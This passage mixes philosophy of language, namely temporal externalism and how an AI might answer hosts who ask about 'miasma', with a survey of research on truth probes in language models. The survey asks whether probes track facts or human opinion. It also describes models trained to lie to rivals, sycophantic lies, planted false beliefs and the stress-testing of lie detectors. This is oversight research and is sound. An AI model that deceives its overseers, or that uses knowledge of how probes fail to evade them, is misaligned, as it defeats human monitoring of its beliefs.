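Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, draws the bolder conclusion from cases like this that later usage can help determine what a word meant earlier. On this view, called temporal externalism, if the islanders end up calling the bomber a bird, then "bird" meant "flying thing" all along, and their grandparents were wrong to say that all birds are alive.

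Jackman also gives the real example of "Grant's zebra", a name naturalists introduced around 1820 for a kind of zebra in Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", and only afterwards discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Of the two kinds, only the Kenyan one has striped feet. So someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, but on Jackman's view the same remark would have been false if the expeditions had gone in a different order.

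This does not require the future to cause anything in the past. If a man buys a lottery ticket on Monday and its number is drawn on Friday, it becomes correct to say that he bought the winning ticket on Monday, although the draw had no effect on the purchase. Jackman argues that anyone who lets past speakers contribute to a word's meaning already thinks of language as a practice extended in time, and that ending the practice at the present would be arbitrary.

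He counts a later change in usage only if it preserves enough of the beliefs and applications that earlier speakers were most attached to, and no rival usage preserves significantly more. "Girl", for example, once applied to children of either sex. Its present use was not one of the ways to make the old use consistent, so people who called boys "girls" were not making a mistake.

Field holds that the grandparents' claim that all birds are alive was neither true nor false, and that the word "bird" changed meaning when the islanders made their choice. Jackman says that the claim's truth was merely unsettled at the time, and that we can now see it was false. Field and Jackman agree about claims that have the same truth value however usage develops, such as "Grant's zebra has stripes". They also largely agree about practices that die out or split before anything settles the meaning, since Jackman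 is willing to use Field's definition in those cases.

Jessica Brown raises the main objection, which Jackman (2005) answers in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*. Brown argues that people defer to their own community about what their words mean, but not to future communities. Suppose linguists in 1820 had used a well-supported theory to predict that people would later apply "Grant's zebra" to several kinds of zebra. A naturalist would expect the name to change its meaning, and would not take the prediction as evidence that some Grant's zebras lacked striped feet.

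Jackman replies that Brown has chosen the wrong kind of change. "Zipper" went from a brand name to a general term because the brand was successful, not because anyone discovered something about fasteners. But people stopped calling whales fish because they learned how much whales have in common with mammals. Only changes made for reasons, like the second, bear on what a word meant before. If someone learned that biochemists would stop classifying a certain substance as a protein within three years, they would naturally suspect that it isn't a protein now.

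This is a good answer for the protein, where the future biochemists have presumably discovered something. It is less convincing for the zebras, because both ways of using the name would have been reasonable, and which one people adopted depended on the order of the expeditions. Jackman points out that the adopted usage was still an improvement on what came before. That gives a naturalist of 1820 a reason to adopt it, but little reason to think he had already meant it. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defends a more cautious version, which rests on speakers' dispositions and may hold only for some words for natural kinds.

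### Whose later usage would count

Even if later usage helps determine what earlier speakers meant, it may not support a single interpretation. Jackman suggests treating Newton's "mass" as a practice that split, with no fact about which quantity Newton meant. But Peter Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that physicists had been abandoning the concept of relativistic mass over the previous fifteen years, and that many now call proper mass simply "mass". A temporal externalist might be tempted to conclude that Newton meant proper mass.

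Jackman's distinction gives a reason to resist. Peter Brown attributes the change to the customs of particle physics and to arguments over which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners. These are good reasons for choosing a definition but not discoveries about moving bodies, since both definitions are compatible with the same equations. The change therefore looks more like the one in "zipper" than the one in "fish".

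The history of "miasma" favours a literal reading. Doctors who accepted germ theory mostly stopped using the word. Social Science Space's *There's Something in the Air, Part 2* (2024) objects to people who present miasma theory as a forerunner of efforts to stop the airborne spread of COVID-19, because the theory was about something very different from infective particles carried on air currents. But scientists sometimes keep a word after rejecting the theory behind it. Physicists kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they found that atoms have parts. Doctors could likewise have kept "miasma" and said it had turned out to be living organisms.

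The AI's hosts have not yet chosen whether to keep the word "miasma" or drop it, and the AI can influence that choice. If it answers "yes" after every ordinary outbreak, they will have a reason to keep the word and may eventually use it for germs. If it tells them that miasma does not exist, they will probably drop the word. On temporal externalism, either answer could help bring about the usage that makes it true.

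A temporal externalist could avoid this by counting only the usage people would have reached without the AI. But they might have taken centuries to discover germs, or never discovered them, and nobody could check the AI's guess about what they would have said. Counting only the usage of human experts would not help much if those experts learned about germs from the AI. If one city kept the word and another dropped it, Jackman would say that neither city's usage settles what the hosts mean. In any case, the hosts need an answer tonight, and the AI cannot get one from a view on which the meaning is still unsettled.

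### Four answers to the hosts

The AI could give a charitable "yes", a literal "no", a refusal or a corrected explanation.

| Kind of answer | After flu spread at the party | After the poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable | Yes. | No. |
| Literal | No. | No. |
| Refusal | I can't answer in those terms. | I can't answer in those terms. |
| Corrected explanation | There was no poisonous vapour. Your guests caught an illness from one another, as people usually do in these outbreaks. | No. Somebody poisoned your guests. |

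The hosts can learn from the charitable answers which outbreaks belong together. Causal accounts of reference mostly support these answers, because infections caused most of the outbreaks from which people got their information about miasma. So do accounts based on function, if people kept using the word because it helped them avoid places where others fell ill. Semantic deference alone doesn't support any particular answer. The hosts may use "miasma" for whatever their doctors use it for, but the doctors have the same mistaken theory, so what their word refers to is still undecided.

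A charitable "yes" can still do harm. Suppose the guests had caught cholera from the well. The hosts would hear that miasma was present, open the windows and go on drinking the water. The answer would correctly group this outbreak with earlier ones, but it would also confirm the belief that led the hosts to the wrong remedy.

The literal "no" avoids confirming that belief. It suits the view that a word refers only to what fits the description speakers associate with it, and also suits Kitcher's proposal when a host is clearly asking about vapours. But if miasma is the only cause of shared illness the hosts know about, the answer could mislead them into concluding that the guests fell ill separately and don't need to be kept apart.

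Field's definition gives some support to refusing when the candidates disagree, as they do about the custard. Refusing would be a poor response to the poisoning, because "Miasma was present" is false on every candidate in that case. Refusing after both parties would also leave the hosts unaware that someone had tried to kill their guests.

The corrected explanation tells the hosts the most, and all of these views can accept it because its truth doesn't depend on what "miasma" refers to. Narrow elicitation doesn't require it, since Christiano and colleagues do not ask the AI to explain germs. But the AI can prevent the worst misunderstandings without teaching the hosts biology. After the cholera party, it could say that the cause was of the kind they usually call miasma, that it was in the well, and that fresh air would not remove it. The hosts could act on this without understanding bacteria,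 though they would have to take it on trust.

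## Whether models' representations of truth follow the facts or human opinion

A developer who does not want to rely on an AI system's answers can examine the network itself, usually with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. A probe could do much of what a direct translator does if it tracked the model's own conclusions, but if it tracked what people believe, it would be no more useful than a human simulator, however well it scored on statements that people can check.

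### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with labelled statements, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false), and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer, they record the model's activity at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. This gives a vector of several thousand numbers. To build one simple probe, they subtract the average vector for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result, w, is a truth direction. A new statement with vector h gets the score w · h, and the probe classifies it as true if the score is high enough.

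A common measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. On statements about animals, all four scored 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58. The probes therefore relied on something the model had learned in training to tell true statements from false ones.

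A high score shows that a simple classifier can recover the labels from the model's activity, but not that the model uses the same information when it answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment with the direction that most changes a model's behaviour when added to its activity. The two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

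### Two labels that almost always agree

A high score also doesn't show whether the probe has detected truth or informed opinion. People label the statements, usually with the help of reference works, which record what informed people believe. A probe that detected "informed people accept this" would be right about Paris every time. If a reference work contained a mistake, the probe would be marked correct for repeating it, as a human simulator would.

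Suppose someone could check 1,000 statements against the facts, and experts turned out to be wrong about ten. A probe that detected expert opinion perfectly would score 99 per cent. A probe that detected the model's own conclusions might make 20 scattered mistakes and score 98 per cent. The first probe would look better, although it would fail on all ten statements that experts got wrong, which are the ones for which people most need a probe.

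Bao and colleagues accept that this affects their own work. They think truth probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because models learn largely by imitating human text. They leave open how such probes would perform on a system more intelligent than humans.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that this kind of overlap can make a probe unreliable. In a simple game, a model is supposed to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either. Jayabahu fitted such a probe to a model that always gave rivals the false answer. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards.

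The first probe's failure was no evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth when it spoke to rivals. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, reached 1.000 on the same activity. It had about twice as many examples to learn from, however, and since the secret number was in the prompt, it may only have found a stored copy. Most truth probes are fitted only on statements that experts are right about, which are like the conversations with allies.

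### Early attempts

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find how language models represent truth without using human labels. Their method turns each question into two contradictory statements, one for "yes" and one for "no", and searches for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two statements confident and opposite scores. Truth fits this pattern because only one of the statements can be true. But expert opinion also fits it whenever experts have settled on an answer, so the method alone cannot distinguish truth from expert opinion.

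Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could also pick out features that had little to do with truth, such as whether a statement agreed with a character described in the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* extends their criticism to a wider range of methods. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas adding stray punctuation changed it by less than 5. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Even a probe trained on correct labels for easy statements about which of two numbers is larger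 made this mistake.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's activity could separate true statements from false ones in several labelled datasets, and that changing the activity along such a direction changed the model's answers. Later results were more mixed. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred poorly between datasets and a model could encode the right answer while giving a wrong one.

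*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reconciles these findings by proposing that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only in one. The paper's probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts within fiction, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. In those cases a person's opinion conflicts with the truth, as it does when experts are wrong. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well, so the models' internal activity contained a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

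In 2023, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose introduced another approach. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever a prompt carried a certain mark, then tested whether a probe could still find the right ones. Jayabahu's game has a similar design. This design lets researchers separate the truth from the model's output, but only by planting the model's errors themselves. An assayer's mistake about gold is different because the training text repeats it as fact.

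### Strong models with weak teachers

Other research, also from 2023, replaced the human labeller with a weaker model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that researchers trained a GPT-4-level model only on the answers of a GPT-2-level model. The student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial fraction of the difference between them. For example, if a teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 90 per cent after training on correct labels, a student that scores 75 per cent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half the difference.

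This is evidence that a model trained on flawed opinions doesn't necessarily learn to simulate them. The student was rewarded only for matching its teacher, yet it came closer to the truth than the teacher did. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theoretical work in which the student's gain over the teacher is larger the more it disagrees with the teacher's labels.

But *Trust Functions* (2026) points out that the student still performs worse than one trained on correct labels. A teacher's confident mistakes can also do great damage when the student later faces a different kind of data. Some explanations of the gain depend on stopping the training early, before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. Human experts may also be easier to simulate than a small model. The student has to learn GPT-2's mistakes from scratch because no textbook describes them, but a model trained on thousands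 of medical textbooks already represents doctors' beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and could learn to repeat them with very little training.

### Truth directions under negation

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes respond to truth or only to familiar combinations of words by training them on affirmative statements and applying them to the negations. A probe that responded only to familiar combinations would give "Paris is not in France" a high score, because Paris and France often appear together. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B, on five with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. The bar for success was lenient (any AUROC above 0.5), but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

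The probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions. In the trivia test, Llama-3.1-8B gave 20 answers to each question, and about 55 per cent were correct. The probe accepted about 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct, which implies that about 20 per cent of the rejected answers were correct.

These results count against the simplest version of the idea that probes detect likelihood, meaning how probable a sentence is as text. They are not evidence that probes detect truth rather than opinion, because a consistent person's opinions obey the rules for "not", "and" and "or" about as well as facts do. For example, anyone who accepts that Paris is in France will reject the claim that it isn't.

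### Playing Darwin

Separating truth from endorsement requires false statements that some group believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) drew on historical beliefs by having models play 15 characters, ten real people such as Darwin and five typical members of past societies. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a difference in how a probe scores the two groups should come from what the character believed.

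In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character. The model then stayed in character on 98 per cent of questions about its identity. The researchers set the probe's scale so that ordinary falsehoods averaged 0 and ordinary truths averaged 1. After the training, falsehoods that the character believed scored 0.43, up 0.05 from before, and truths that the character accepted scored 0.86. When challenged, the model maintained the character's false beliefs 14 per cent of the time and the character's true beliefs 65 per cent of the time.

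The probe's scores therefore mostly did not follow the character's opinions. For all 15 characters, the role-play shifted scores slightly in favour of false statements that the character believed over those the character would have rejected. Even before the role-play, the false statements that the character believed scored about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Past belief probably doesn't explain this, because the matching statements that the character would have rejected had similar scores. Both groups may sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is in Japan".

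A more thorough kind of character training had a larger effect, raising the score of the character's false beliefs by 0.12. After this training, the model defended those beliefs 62 per cent of the time and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This training seems to have begun to change what the model treated as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to detect which falsehoods a character would have believed. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel). The model could therefore represent what people once believed separately from what is true.

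This is good evidence that truth probes do not detect endorsement by the person a model is playing. But the people the models played are dead, and the training text is full of corrections to their mistakes. The researchers relied on today's experts to decide which statements were false. Their results show that the truth direction matches modern opinion where it differs from older opinion, as we would expect whether it tracks the facts or the current consensus. They also acknowledge that their probes might be tracking coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

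### Invented worlds

If a truth direction tracked the facts themselves, it should still classify a false claim as false after the model is trained on many documents that assert the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, usually one claim per copy. One copy's false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The training used 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

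The team then applied probes trained on general knowledge. For most of the claims, the probes classified the invented version as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mostly claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any single direction could separate the invented falsehoods from real truths. They trained a smaller model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 other facts for comparison. They fitted each probe on all the subjects except one, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training text ended and three of the five plausible events dated before that. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without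 disbelieving it. For instance, their invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have detected that.

Stating a false claim in the prompt also made the ordinary probes classify it as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when someone argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept such claims helped it keep them, though it still abandoned them when challenged repeatedly. *Not One Belief* cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true. A probe's score can therefore reflect what the model has just been told, even if the model would soon abandon it.

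Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, invented four worlds that differed in why people use AI assistants. In one, users mostly wanted to help others, in another they mostly wanted to exploit them, and in the other two they wanted to get ahead legitimately or just finish a task. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 documents from each world. They also fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations. In each trained copy, this direction gave higher scores to the claims of that copy's own world than to those of the other worlds. The pattern held when the researchers negated the claims, which makes it less likely that the direction was responding only to familiar phrases.

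The copies also acted on what they had read. In a game where players can send each other money, the copy from the exploitative world sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of keeping nearly everything, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

In both studies, the truth direction followed the training text, so it measures at most what a model believes. That does not make it a measure of opinion, since a person raised on false textbooks would also take their contents for facts. But the invented documents taught each model both that a claim was true and that people accepted it, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the direction follows. The claim about cakes appeared in textbooks and news stories as common knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues' documents presented users' motives as an established finding or an assumption.

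The method could separate fact from opinion with an experiment that neither team tried. Researchers could write documents from a world where every baker believes cakes should be baked at 450°F, but kitchen records show that cakes burn at that temperature and come out well at 350°F. A model trained on these documents would have reason to conclude that the bakers were wrong, and the researchers could check which temperature its truth direction classified as correct.

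### When the model rejects a right answer

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, came closest to a decisive design, but compared the truth with the model's own judgement rather than with that of experts. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and about actors in films. Lu selected questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly on different attempts. The model then had to say whether it believed each of the two answers was correct. Lu kept the cases in which it was confident and sorted the answers into four groups:

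- A: right, and the model accepts it
- B: right, but the model rejects it
- C: wrong, but the model accepts it
- D: wrong, and the model rejects it

Ordinary tests mostly compare A with D, where correctness and judgement agree. If μ is a group's average activity, the usual direction is μA − μD, which is the sum of two others:

Judgement direction = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

Correctness direction = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

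A probe that mainly detected correctness would score group B (right answers the model rejected) above group C (wrong answers the model accepted), and one that mainly detected the model's judgement would do the opposite. Lu fitted probes on one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, even probes fitted using only correctness as the label tended to score C above B, with the answer from C scoring higher between 57 and 87 per cent of the time.

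The judgement direction also transferred between subjects, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction did worse than chance in every case (0.17 to 0.44). Lu cautions that the study covered only confident judgements by fairly small models, and only linear directions.

This is fairly good news for someone who wants a truth probe to report what a model believes, because a faithful report should reject a right answer when the model wrongly rejects it. However, Lu established what the models believed by asking them, and a model that answers as people would might answer "yes" to a claim it had worked out to be false. The experiment also included no mistaken expert views, since the errors were the models' own slips in arithmetic or memory.

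### Four groups of statements

A test that could settle the matter would replace the model's judgement with that of experts. It would need both true and false statements, with some of each that experts accept and some that they reject. Researchers would fit a probe on the statements experts are right about and apply it to those they are wrong about. Negating a false claim that experts accept gives a true one that they reject, so a single mistake could supply two statements for the second set. The probe would then have to work on negated statements, and Bao and colleagues found that probes did so on every topic only in their most capable model.

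Expert opinion and likelihood make the same predictions for all four groups, because experts mostly write what they believe. Two more groups would help to separate them. One would contain falsehoods that experts reject but many people repeat, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) uses 50 such falsehoods. The other would contain truths that experts would accept if asked but that hardly anyone writes down, such as that a kilogram of gold takes up about 52 cubic centimetres.

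| Statements | If the probe detects what the model has worked out | If it detects expert opinion | If it detects likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, experts accept | High | High | High |
| True, experts reject | High | Low | Low |
| False, experts accept | Low | High | High |
| False, experts reject | Low | Low | Low |
| Popular myth that experts reject | Low | Low | High |
| Accepted truth that people rarely write down | High | High | Low |

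The second column applies only where the model knows better than the experts. If the model shares their mistake, a faithful report of its belief will repeat the mistake, and the probe will look as if it detects opinion. So researchers need separate evidence of what the model has worked out. Asking it would not be enough, for the same reason that Lu's result is hard to interpret. Success at a task that depends on the fact would be better evidence, such as correctly predicting an instrument's readings on a batch of metal that every assayer had misjudged. On the view that a state's function fixes its content, this success would also help show that the state was about the metal rather than the assayers' verdict.

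If a probe gave high scores to the experts' mistakes, researchers could fit a second probe on all the groups together, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals. If the second probe succeeded on new statements, the model would have represented the truth all along, and the first probe would have picked up the wrong feature. Researchers could then push the model's activity along the second probe's direction and see whether its answers changed.

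Ordinary datasets contain few statements on which the facts and human opinion differ, and researchers sometimes remove them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes an experiment that discarded every question on which the model's usual answer differed from the accepted one. This made sense for a study of whether models hide what they know, but it excluded any case where the model might have been right and the accepted answer wrong.

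Analysing the rare cases separately can change a result. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activity predicts its success on a question better than another model's activity does. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, and across all the questions the model's own activity had little or no advantage. On factual questions that only one model got right, it had a small but consistent advantage of about 5 per cent. The study found no advantage in mathematics.

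*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a suitable task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, at which models beat people. Researchers could collect people's guesses, fit a probe on the pairs that most people got right, and test it on the pairs that most people got wrong. The bloggers' profiles would give the correct answers. The people guessing would not be experts in any strong sense, and the model may have little idea of what they would guess. But researchers could measure the facts, human opinion and the model's superior ability on the same questions.

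### Models that stop in 1913

Researchers could also study expert mistakes using models trained only on text written up to a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several. Ranke-4B comes in versions with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Unlike a modern model playing Darwin, such a model would not have been trained on the later corrections. Researchers could take statements that the experts of 1913 got wrong and label them using modern knowledge.

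Most of those mistakes would be useless for the test, because a model trained only on what the experts had read would usually share them. The test needs mistakes that evidence already in print could have exposed. In 1913 most geologists believed that the continents had always been where they are now, although naturalists had described matching fossils on both sides of the South Atlantic. A model might learn to predict descriptions of fossils better by representing the two coasts as once joined. If it did, but its truth direction still favoured fixed continents, that would be strong evidence that the direction followed opinion. No one seems to have tried this yet.

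Current models may also be too weak for it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models were much better at writing their own answers. No model represented the period in a fully convincing way.

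It is also hard to be sure that a model's training data contains no later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing TypewriterLM on 2,344 historical events, since a correct answer about an event after 1913 could reveal modern text in its training data. The paper adds that even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account of it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar check on a model of classical Chinese, which measured how well it predicted the text of histories of the years before and after 1840. It did worse on the later years, but so did other models of old texts whose training data did not stop in 1840. If a model from 1913 did favour moving continents, its developers would first have to rule out that it had learned the idea from later text.
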